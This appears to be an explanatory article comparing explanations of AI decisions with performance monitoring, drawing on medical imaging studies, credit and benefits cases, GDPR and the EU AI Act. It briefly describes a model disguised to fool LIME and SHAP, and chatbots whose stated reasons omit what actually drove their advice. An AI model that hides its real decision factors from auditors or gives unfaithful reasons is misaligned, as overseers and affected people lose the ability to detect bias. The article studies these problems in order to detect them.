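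This shows what a dishonest company could do, but it isn't evidence that any company has done it. Anyone who could read the code would see the trick. An auditor could also use both LIME and SHAP, because the models that fooled LIME did not fool SHAP. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against such attacks.

Monitoring would expose this model almost immediately if the agency knew defendants' race. An agency that counted outputs by race would find that the model rated 100% of Black defendants high-risk and 0% of the others. The disguise would not hide this bias, because monitoring uses real cases, which are the ones the model treats unfairly. A subtler bias would take much longer to find.

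### Clinicians and a deliberately biased model

An accurate explanation can also fail to expose an error if the reader doesn't see what is wrong. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published in 2023. They showed 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians had to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

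Each clinician diagnosed two patients alone and six with AI predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used a model they had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or older. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a *heatmap*, which colours the parts of the X-ray that mattered most to the prediction.

Without AI, clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points:

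| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the 11 points lost because of the biased model, but this could easily be due to chance, since the 95% range for their effect runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may help a little, but they clearly don't recover the full loss.

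The heatmaps were accurate. For the model that relied on age, they highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, although pneumonia is a lung disease. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Babic and colleagues had warned in 2021 that people tend to turn explanations into misleading stories, and a doctor who already suspects pneumonia may well find a reason to accept an odd heatmap.

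An audit that separated patients by age would easily have exposed this model's error. Suppose experts checked five patients over 80 who didn't have pneumonia and found that the model had flagged all five. An ordinary model that wrongly flags 10% of patients without pneumonia would do this by chance only once in 100,000 such checks. But the audit would come too late for those five patients, whereas a heatmap that the doctor understood could have helped them at once.

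*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites this trial while arguing that explanations can make people worse at detecting errors. The trial doesn't support that claim, because the biased model did slightly more damage without heatmaps than with them. The paper also cites other evidence for the claim.

### Why studies need to include wrong advice

Newer research on doctors and medical images also finds little benefit from heatmaps. The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rates only eight of its 51 studies as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time without AI, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

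Another of the eight compared three kinds of explanation among 118 people. Counterfactual explanations, in this case altered images, did better than LIME and a third method on understanding, trust and satisfaction. However, the participants were not medical experts, and people can be satisfied with an explanation of a wrong answer. Heatmaps also got high ratings for trust in a survey of 97 clinicians, but the survey could not show whether the heatmaps improved anyone's decisions.

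*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain in accuracy, but the researchers only used cases in which the AI's advice was correct. An explanation that made people trust all advice more would look helpful in such a study, so even a real gain doesn't show that explanations help people notice mistakes.

Suppose an AI system gives advice on 1,000 patients and is wrong about 100 of them. Suppose also, for simplicity, that doctors who reject wrong advice decide correctly and doctors who reject correct advice decide wrongly.

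| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice that doctors accept | 720 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong advice that doctors reject | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Correct decisions | 77% | 84% |

The explanations improve the doctors' decisions overall, but the doctors catch 20 fewer of the AI's mistakes. A hospital might welcome this result, but not if it relied on doctors to catch a faulty model's mistakes. If the AI later got 500 of the 1,000 patients wrong, the same doctors would decide correctly for 60% of patients with explanations and 65% without them.

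Stan, Stiglic and Juarez (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, recommend comparing people who see explanations with people who don't, while keeping the AI's predictions the same. Studies would measure how often each group detects errors, accepts good advice and rejects bad advice.

The type of explanation may affect whether people notice an AI system's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognise that the system was wrong. But when the decision was right and the explanation was flawed, most people tried to reconcile the two instead of doubting the decision. Misleading images were often more persuasive than errors in text. People were more likely to question the AI when an image and a text contradicted each other.

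### Looking for a cue that nobody has named

Engineers have more time than doctors and can examine many explanations before a model goes into use. They often look for a *spurious cue*, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations reveal such cues to someone who doesn't know what to look for.

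The researchers planted the cues in the training images. In one task, a model had to estimate a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. The researchers added a hospital's tag to every training image of a child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to rely on the tag. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. For comparison, the researchers also trained normal models that did not rely on any of these cues.

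They then gave both kinds of model images with a tag, and measured how closely each heatmap resembled an ideal one that marks only the tag. A similarity of 1 would be a perfect match. The table shows the range across four heatmap methods:

| Task | Model that relies on the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65 to 0.81 | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.63 |
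| Dog breeds | 0.71 to 0.88 | 0.73 to 0.81 |

The heatmaps mark the tag when the model relies on it, but they also tend to mark it when the model doesn't. For dog breeds, the heatmaps from the two kinds of model are almost impossible to tell apart. An engineer who saw a bright spot on the tag could easily reject a sound model. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model relied on blur, even when the researchers knew about it. If an engineer only has images without the tag, the heatmaps can't mark it.

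Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues and others did not. These are the median answers:

| Explanation | No warning, normal model | No warning, faulty model | Warning, normal model | Warning, faulty model |
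|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The concept method measures how much a prediction depends on an idea the user has defined in advance, such as "striped". It was the only method that led people to reject the faulty model, and only if they had been warned. Without a warning, heatmaps and concepts lowered the median from 4 to 3, so they may have made people a little more doubtful, but not enough to reject the model.

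*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses a different measure and concludes, more optimistically, that some post hoc explanations may reveal unknown cues. The disagreement is partly about whether people would notice the differences that a computer can measure between two sets of explanations. An engineer usually has no sound copy of the model to compare it with.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

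Spurious cues also occur without anyone planting them. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai but only about 1% of those from the other two sources. A model could therefore do well by recognising where an image came from.

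Recognising the hospital turned out to be easy. A network that Zech and colleagues trained for this purpose identified more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai correctly. Before that, they had trained a model to detect pneumonia using images from both places. The table shows its AUC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect):

| Test images | AUC |
|---|---|
| NIH and Mount Sinai together | 0.93 |
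| Mount Sinai only | 0.81 |
| NIH only | 0.73 |
| Indiana, which supplied no training images | 0.82 |

A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by hospital had an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images. That is higher than the model's AUC within either hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help. Calculating performance separately for each hospital is therefore enough to reveal the problem.

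Heatmaps, unlike these figures, showed that the network that identified hospitals had learned to look for a metal token, which technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. But covering the token would not have solved the problem, because on average about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied the approach of several published models. Those models had learned from COVID-19 images collected from scientific articles and websites, and from images of patients without COVID-19 taken at a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two collections was enough to identify the diagnosis. On images from elsewhere, their models lost half of their predictive performance.

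Heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, as well as arrows drawn on the images. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers between images of patients with and without COVID-19. A marker typical of COVID-19 images raised the predicted odds of the disease, and the effect was larger than that of swapping random patches of the same size. The swap matters because a heatmap may highlight a marker that the model ignores, as Adebayo and colleagues found.

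DeGrave and colleagues argue that explanations should be a prerequisite for clinical use, because testing a model at another hospital can miss its reliance on a cue that exists there too. For example, in both of their datasets, patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from those without it. A model that relied on positioning might keep a low error rate at a new hospital.

Zech and colleagues give a clearer example of the harm this can do. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It would then perform well in any hospital where most patients with a collapsed lung already have a tube, but could miss the new patients in the emergency department who need the diagnosis most. Monitoring would reveal this if the hospital calculated the error rate separately for patients without a tube. A heatmap that kept highlighting tubes could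 prompt someone to do so.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

The best argument for inspecting models comes from a project in the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals hoped to admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. A neural network made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up a weight for each feature.

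The researchers also trained a system that wrote readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have denied patients with asthma the care that had lowered their risk.

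The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected it for asthma, but they did not know what else the network had learned. For instance, it might have rated pregnant women as low-risk for the same reason. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the problem with a newer kind of interpretable model. It gives each patient a risk score by adding up separate terms:

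risk score = baseline + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each term fⱼ depends on one feature, such as age, and doctors can view it as a graph. A few other terms depend on two features, and doctors can view these as coloured maps. For example, a body temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the score. One point raises a 10% risk of dying to about 23%.

They trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on 4,352 others. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the better of two black-box methods, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy compared with these methods. The neural network from the 1990s had an AUC only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression on this dataset.

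The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, and also that a history of chest pain or chronic lung disease seemed to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more intensive care. The 1990s system had no rule about chest pain, and the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that nobody recognised that problem until they could read the newer model. Reading the older system's rules had therefore exposed the asthma problem but missed others.

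The graphs also showed that the records contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal heart rate as zero.

None of these problems would have lowered the model's test score. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that the test rewards a model for learning such patterns, because the patients in the test data received the same special care.

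Monitoring would have found the danger only after patients had died. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die in intensive care, but 20% would die at home. A hospital that monitored these patients separately would need to send about 30 of them home to detect the difference with reasonable confidence. About six of those 30 would die, compared with one or two in intensive care. If doctors ignored the model and kept sending patients with asthma to intensive care, its predictions would stay accurate and monitoring would not raise an alarm.

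### London's reply

The philosopher Alex John London thinks people draw the wrong lesson from this case. The low score for asthma patients is correct as a prediction of who dies under current care, and it could help a hospital find patients who need more than the usual treatment. The mistake was to use the model to decide who needs hospital care, which nobody had tested it to do. Caruana similarly calls the model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to choose treatments.

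London also points out that the problem goes well beyond asthma. Every patient in the data received some treatment, so every predicted risk reflects the care that such patients usually get. Editing the asthma graph doesn't change the other graphs. Doctors can set the asthma graph to zero or make it positive, but the new value is an untested guess, because the data don't show how many asthma patients would have died without intensive care.

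This is a good objection to the idea that reading a model makes it safe, but it doesn't show that reading was unnecessary. The project was meant to guide admissions from the beginning, and the strange rule led the researchers to see that their data were unsuitable for that. London's principle would have required them to test the model for that task, but a trial would have meant sending some high-risk patients home, while reading the rule exposed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

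It worked because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. If the model had wrongly linked low risk to an obscure blood value, they might not have noticed. The success also came from reading the whole model rather than an explanation of one decision. An attribution for a patient without asthma might not have included asthma.

### Reasons that language models give

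A language model can write an explanation of its own decision that is easy to read but not necessarily true. For example, the benefits agency's chatbot might advise a person not to apply and give their income as the reason, even though the advice depended on their name.

The agency could test this by sending 200 enquiries twice, changing only the name the second time. If the advice changes in 12 pairs and none of the stated reasons mentions the name, the explanations omit something that affected the advice. Reading the 400 explanations one at a time would not reveal this, because each could sound sensible. The agency has to compare outputs across many cases, as it does in monitoring.

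Stan and colleagues describe an evaluation in which language models assessed thyroid ultrasound findings, presented once in words and once as numbers. The models often gave inconsistent answers to the two versions. Clinicians also rated the quality of the models' reasoning, but Stan and colleagues warn that a high rating is not evidence that the stated reasons show how the model reached its answer.

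Developers can avoid part of the problem by not letting the language model make the decision. Stan and colleagues also describe a nutrition advice system in which a structured database of diseases, nutrients and foods determines the recommendation, and the language model only puts it into words. At the benefits agency, a program could apply the income ceiling and pass the result to the chatbot. The agency would still have to check that the chatbot reported the result correctly.

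### Which faults each practice finds first

Explanations of single decisions have a weak record of exposing errors and bias. They did not protect clinicians from a biased model, and people who didn't know what to look for mostly failed to find planted cues. Inspection worked much better when experts could read the whole model, or when researchers already suspected a cue and tested for it by changing the input.

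| Fault | What is likely to find it first |
|---|---|
| The error rate rises after an update or a change in the inputs | Monitoring with labels |
| The system treats recorded groups very differently | Monitoring by group |
| A developer has hidden the use of race from LIME and SHAP | Monitoring by group, or reading the code |
| The model relies on which hospital an image came from | Comparing results within and between hospitals, then heatmaps to look for the cue |
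| The model relies on a cue that exists in every hospital | Heatmaps, followed by a test that changes the cue |
| A prediction is accurate only because of the care patients already receive | Experts reading an interpretable model before launch |

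## What a person can ask about a single decision

As long as the error rate at the invented benefits agency stays at 5%, no monitor raises an alarm. The monitors are working properly, but 500 people a month still get a wrong decision. Three hundred of them go without money they are entitled to. The other 200 receive money they are not entitled to and may have to repay it years later. The monthly audit finds only about 20 of these errors.

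Applicants are often best placed to notice the rest, since they know their own income and savings. But none of the 2,100 refused applicants knows whether their refusal is one of the 300 wrong ones, so the agency has to give all of them the same chance to find out.

### Four things to ask for

| What the person needs | Example | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| To learn which facts the system used | The file shows a monthly income of £1,450 | A copy of the data |
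| To correct them | The payslip shows £1,250 | Somebody who can change the record and run the system again |
| To contest the reasoning | The system counted a single back payment as regular income | A reason code, and a caseworker who can overrule the system |
| To know what would change the result | The system would have approved the application at £1,300 | An explanation of how the model behaves |

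Only the last of these always requires an explanation of the model. An applicant can spot a typing error in a copy of the data without knowing how the system weighs income against savings.

A *reason code* is a short standard phrase, such as "income above the limit". It shows the applicant which part of the file to check, and a caseworker can then apply the law to the facts without knowing how the system reached its answer. But if the system is a black box, the agency needs a method for choosing the code. In the earlier example, SHAP gave −0.35 for income and −0.10 for savings, so the code would be "income". A reason code chosen this way is a shortened post hoc explanation and can be wrong for the same reasons as a full one. A wrong code does less harm if the caseworker reviews the whole application, not just the stated reason.

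Human review is not enough if the complaint is about the model itself. Suppose a system refused someone a benefit because of their postcode, but their income was also too high to qualify. The caseworker will uphold the refusal without discovering that the system used the postcode. The refusal is still right for this applicant, because the law fixes the criteria for the benefit. But no law determines who deserves a loan, so a dispute about a refused loan is largely about whether the lender's reasons are acceptable. An explanation therefore matters more where the decision-maker sets its own criteria.

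Better information can also make human review more efficient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agency's refusal letters give no details, and that 20% of the 300 wrongly refused people appeal, along with 5% of the 1,800 others. That makes 150 appeals, of which 60 succeed. If the letter listed the facts the system used, perhaps half of the wrongly refused people would appeal, along with the same number of others. The agency would then receive 240 appeals, of which 150 would succeed. At half an hour per appeal, it would correct 90 more wrong refusals for 45 extra hours. The monthly audit takes 200 hours and finds about 12 wrong refusals, although its main purpose is to estimate the error rate.

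Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, note that researchers studying what makes an explanation good rarely directly involve the people whom the decisions affect. Their own study asked 39 clinicians, developers and theorists. It defines an explanation in health care as a tool to help the system's user, but the user is usually not the patient.

### Whether a good average justifies one refusal

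If an applicant asks why they were refused, the agency could answer that its system is right 95% of the time. That is a reason for the agency to use the system, but it doesn't explain why this applicant should be refused.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a well-known example of the difference in 1977. A thousand people are watching a rodeo, but only 499 of them have paid. A randomly chosen spectator has probably not paid, yet it would seem unjust for a court to order that person to pay on this evidence alone. The benefits system has better evidence because it uses facts about the applicant. But an applicant who is told only the error rate cannot tell what those facts were or whether they were right.

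No single error rate applies to this applicant. The system is wrong in 5% of all decisions, 14% of refusals, and 21% of decisions with a score close to the cut-off. Each figure is correct for its group, and the agency could report the one that sounds best.

The objection is strongest where people have a right to a particular result. If the law grants the benefit to everyone with an income below £1,300, someone earning £1,250 is entitled to it, however well the system has done with other people. Patients have no comparable right to a particular diagnosis. They want the one most likely to be correct, and a good record is direct evidence of that. This is probably why the argument from reliability comes mainly from medicine, and even there Babic and colleagues make an exception for rationing.

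Defenders of opaque systems reply that people's own reasons are often rationalisations. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. A caseworker's letter may be no more accurate about what caused a refusal than a post hoc explanation of a machine's decision, so it seems unfair to demand more of the machine.

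This reply is right about psychology, but it leaves out much of the purpose of giving reasons. If a caseworker writes that the applicant's income is above £1,300, an applicant who earns less can disprove this with a payslip, even if the real cause of the refusal was the caseworker's bad mood. The reason is useful because it would justify the refusal if true, and because the agency has to reverse the refusal if the reason is false. An agency can hold an AI system's refusals to the same standard.

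Hidden causes are still a problem, and a more serious one when a single system decides 10,000 applications a month than when a bad-tempered caseworker decides some of them. Stated reasons won't reveal a hidden cause in either case, so the agency needs comparisons like the paired enquiries that tested its chatbot. These comparisons are much easier to run on software than on caseworkers, who may remember the first application in a pair.

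### Advice that an update makes wrong

A counterfactual explanation can give a refused loan applicant something to work towards. The lender looks for an altered application x′ that is as close as possible to the real one, x, and that its model f would approve:

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≥ 0.50

Here d measures how much the applicant would have to change. Suppose the lender uses this simple model, with income and savings in thousands of pounds:

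score = 0.015 × income + 0.020 × savings

An applicant with an income of £24,000 and savings of £2,000 has a score of 0.40. The lender explains that savings of £7,000 would have been enough, because they would raise the score to exactly 0.50. The applicant saves another £5,000 over the next year and applies again. But the lender has retrained its model in the meantime:

score = 0.016 × income + 0.012 × savings

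The applicant's score is now 0.468, and the lender refuses again. Under the new model, the applicant would need about £9,700.

The explanation was correct when the lender gave it. But the smallest sufficient change puts the applicant exactly on the line between approval and refusal, so a slight move in that line can lead to another refusal. If an update is equally likely to move the line in either direction, about half of the people who follow the advice will be refused again.

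Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju proposed a remedy in 2021. In a simplified form, the lender looks for a change that every plausible future version of the model would accept. If the weight of savings might fall to 0.012 and the weight of income might stay at 0.015, the lender would recommend savings of about £11,700. This advice would still have worked after the update, but if the model had stayed the same, the applicant would have had to save £4,700 more than necessary. The method protects people only against the updates that the lender thought of.

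The lender could instead promise to honour its advice for a year. It would then bear the cost if the new model correctly treated savings as a weaker predictor of repayment than the lender had thought. The advice itself could make savings a weaker predictor if many applicants borrowed money from relatives for a month to increase their savings.

A lender can also monitor how often its advice works. If 200 people follow the advice and reapply, and the lender approves only 110 of them, the advice failed 45% of the time.

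Babic and colleagues suggest letting people request outputs for different inputs. Their example is a decision aid that doctors and prospective parents use together when a baby may be born too early to survive. It shows them how uncertain factors affect the risks and benefits of treatment. A loan applicant could use a similar tool to check whether savings of £6,000 or £8,000 would be enough, and check again after an update before saving more.

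Correcting a factual error is a more lasting remedy than changing one's circumstances. If the applicant's income really is £1,250, a new version of the benefits system should approve the application too, unless the law has changed.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, clarified what they can ask for.

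A mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. She asked how the assessment worked. Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret and told her little more than that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". The information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

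An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the data about her, the formula, the value she had been given for each factor, and the ranges of data that lead to the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

The Court of Justice took a different approach:

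- The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is short and clear.
- The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it.
- It may be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.
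- If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access in such cases.

The Court of Justice treats the explanation as a way to help people exercise other rights. The GDPR also lets people obtain a copy of their data, have errors corrected, ask for a human to intervene, and contest the decision. CK could not properly contest the decision without knowing the reasons for it. The ruling therefore covers all four needs in the table above, with people checking their data through the right to a copy, which is separate from the right to an explanation.

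The words "actually applied" may be a problem for companies that use LIME, which fits a simple formula that played no part in the decision. A counterfactual seems safer, because the company can run the altered application through the real model. But the Court did not discuss particular methods.

The process was also slow, and few people would go through it for a phone contract. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, but the Court of Justice did not rule until February 2025. The Vienna court then still had to decide what Dun & Bradstreet must give her.

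Anyone can ask for a copy of their data and have errors corrected, whether a person or a system made the decision. But the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, and the supporting right to an explanation, apply to decisions based solely on automated processing. If a caseworker genuinely considers each case before refusing it, the applicant may not be able to rely on those three rights.

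### What the EU's AI Act adds

The AI Act contains both duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act as the EU amended it in July 2026.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation that uses a high-risk system. The right applies if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision need not be fully automated, so Article 86 can help people who have no right to an explanation under the GDPR. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

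High-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness or eligibility for essential public benefits. Article 86 covers only the uses listed in one annex of the act, and most AI medical devices are high-risk under a different annex. A patient therefore usually has no right under Article 86 to an explanation of an AI diagnosis. This fits the view that accuracy matters more than explanation in diagnosis.

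Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The provider must also check that the system still meets the act's requirements. The benefits agency's supplier would need the agency's help, because the agency has the decisions and the experts' labels. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance, including a template for monitoring plans. It was originally supposed to adopt a binding template by February 2026.

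The amendments entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The National Law Review (2026) reports that they postpone the obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as systems used for credit assessment, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027.

It is less clear when Articles 72 and 86 take effect. They are in a chapter that has applied since August 2, 2026, but they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The two duties probably have little practical effect before then, but the amended act doesn't expressly settle the question. Older systems have more time to comply. If the benefits agency's system is already in use by December 2027 and nobody significantly changes its design, the deadline is August 2, 2030.

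A monitor that compares groups also needs to know who belongs to them. The GDPR restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and some other matters, though not on age or sex. A new Article 4a of the AI Act allows organisations to use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. Among other conditions:

- No other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would do the job.
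- The organisation protects the data, limits who can see them and does not pass them on.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if their retention period ends.
- It records why it needed them.

These conditions suit a single investigation better than continuous monitoring. Five agencies could not easily pool individual records of race to get a larger sample, though they might be able to share totals. An agency that has corrected a disparity and deleted the data would need to collect new data to check whether the disparity had returned. Article 4a permits organisations that merely use a high-risk system to run such checks but does not require them to.

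### Reasons and disparities in US law

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. It cannot just say that an applicant's score was too low. If a scoring system made the decision, the reasons must be factors the system scored.

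A reason code satisfies this rule. The official commentary does not require lenders to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it states that more than four reasons are unlikely to be helpful. An applicant may therefore learn that savings were a problem but not how much would have been enough. If the refusal was based on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets the applicant see the report and dispute errors in it.

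No equally clear rule requires lenders to monitor differences between groups. The main legal incentive to do so has been *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended to discriminate. The monitor of Upstart's lending model applied this idea when it looked for a fairer alternative.

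Federal support for the disparate-impact doctrine weakened in 2025. In April, an executive order directed agencies to give its enforcement low priority. In November, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the doctrine from its equal credit regulation. Neither step could by itself overturn the Supreme Court's 2015 decision that the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, allows disparate-impact claims. A lender that stopped measuring disparities would also have less warning of intentional discrimination, which is illegal with or without the doctrine.

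Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, combined both duties. An organisation that used a high-risk system to refuse someone a loan or a job would have to give the principal reasons, let the person correct wrong data, and offer an appeal with human review where feasible. It would also have to assess the system for discrimination every year. In August 2025, the legislature postponed the law's start from February to June 30, 2026. Lawmakers were still debating its content at that point, so the 2024 version shows how a statute can combine the duties but may not reflect what companies in Colorado must do now.

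| Law | What it gives the person | What it requires across many decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Data, correction, explanation, human review | No explicit duty to track error rates |
| EU AI Act | Explanation from the organisation that uses the system | Monitoring by the provider |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Principal reasons for a refusal | No explicit duty to track error rates |
| Colorado's law as passed in 2024 | Reasons, correction, appeal | Yearly checks for discrimination |

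Where a law requires both explanations of individual decisions and performance monitoring, fulfilling one duty does not fulfil the other. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had proved that 99% of its scores were right, it would still have owed CK an explanation. A provider whose customers explained every refusal perfectly would still need the performance data that Article 72 requires. But the same records can help with both duties. If the benefits agency stores the inputs, output and system version for every decision, it can use them to answer an applicant and to calculate an error rate.

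### What complaints reveal about groups

A refused applicant cannot tell from one letter whether the lender treats similar people differently, because discrimination is often visible only across many cases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that organisations should therefore analyse complaints together, and that reporting systems which don't do this seem to have had little impact beyond the individual reports. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a suspected violation. The authority must take complaints into account in its supervision, but the act does not prescribe a statistical method for doing so.

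In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) propose comparing each group's share of complaints with its share of everyone the system has dealt with, because complaints alone are not enough to calculate an error rate. Minority-language speakers make up 2% of the benefits agency's applicants. If they make 3.5% of the complaints, they are overrepresented by a factor of 1.75.

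They might be overrepresented because the system harms them more often or because they complain more readily. Dai and colleagues handle this by assuming a limit, b, on how many complaints the group makes for each actual harm, compared with the average:

group's rate of harm / average rate of harm ≥ overrepresentation / b

If b is 1.25, the system harms minority-language speakers at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4 times as often as the average applicant. The complaints don't show what b is, so the agency has to justify its assumption in some other way. If a charity began helping minority-language speakers complain, b could easily double.

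The opposite problem is harder to notice. If the system wrongly refused minority-language speakers four times as often as other people, but they were only a quarter as likely to complain about it, their 2% share of complaints would not look unusual.

Dai and colleagues use a betting test like those for error rates to decide when the evidence is strong enough. Suppose the agency wants to know whether minority-language speakers make more than 3% of successful appeals, which is 1.5 times their share of applicants. It starts with a stake of £1. Each successful appeal by a member of the group can raise the stake by up to 97%, in which case each one by somebody else lowers it by 3%. If the system wrongly refuses the group four times as often as others and everyone is equally likely to appeal, the group will make about 7.5% of successful appeals. The stake will then reach £20 after about 130 successful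 appeals, which takes just over two months at 60 a month. A random audit would take about four months to detect an equally large gap in error rates.

If the agency tests 50 groups at once, the stake has to reach £1,000, which takes about 300 successful appeals. Dai and colleagues consider this correction fairly mild, because testing 50 times as many groups makes the wait far less than three times as long. If two groups suffer equally, the agency usually detects the larger one first.

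### Vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues first tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. The reports came from VAERS, a US database of suspected side effects. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and allowed a 10% chance of ever raising a false alarm for any group. The table shows when the betting test would have raised an alarm in 2021:

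| Overrepresentation tested | Men aged 18 to 29 | Males aged 12 to 17 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 times | After 61 reports (March 23) | After 241 reports (May 8) |
| More than 2.5 times | After 69 reports (March 28) | After 259 reports (May 11) |
| More than 3 times | After 80 reports (April 5) | After 302 reports (May 15) |

Young men do have a higher risk of this side effect, so the test found the right groups. It also needed fewer reports than the studies that first identified them. But Dai and colleagues already knew which condition to look for. In early 2021, someone would first have had to suspect myocarditis, perhaps from the case studies doctors were publishing. The researchers also had to estimate how many people in each group had been vaccinated, because the official figures gave age and sex only separately.

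The order of the reports also affected how soon the betting test raised an alarm. Dai and colleagues shuffled the reports 100 times, and the test raised an alarm within 100 reports in about 80 of the runs.

Their second test is closer to an AI system that makes decisions about people. It uses 2019 applications to three large US mortgage lenders, in which journalists had found racial disparities. Dai and colleagues counted it as a harm if a lender refused someone whose debts were low relative to their income, and they compared 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. Since nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, they simulated them in three ways:

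- People in good financial health complain most. The chance of a complaint falls from 90% for those with healthy finances to 10% for those who are struggling.
- Everyone who is refused complains.
- People in poor financial health complain most, with the chances reversed.

The table shows how many complaints the betting test needed on average, and how much more often than average the first group it flagged had actually been harmed:

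| Who complains | Complaints needed to show overrepresentation above 1.2 | Actual harm | Complaints needed to show overrepresentation above 1.8 | Actual harm |
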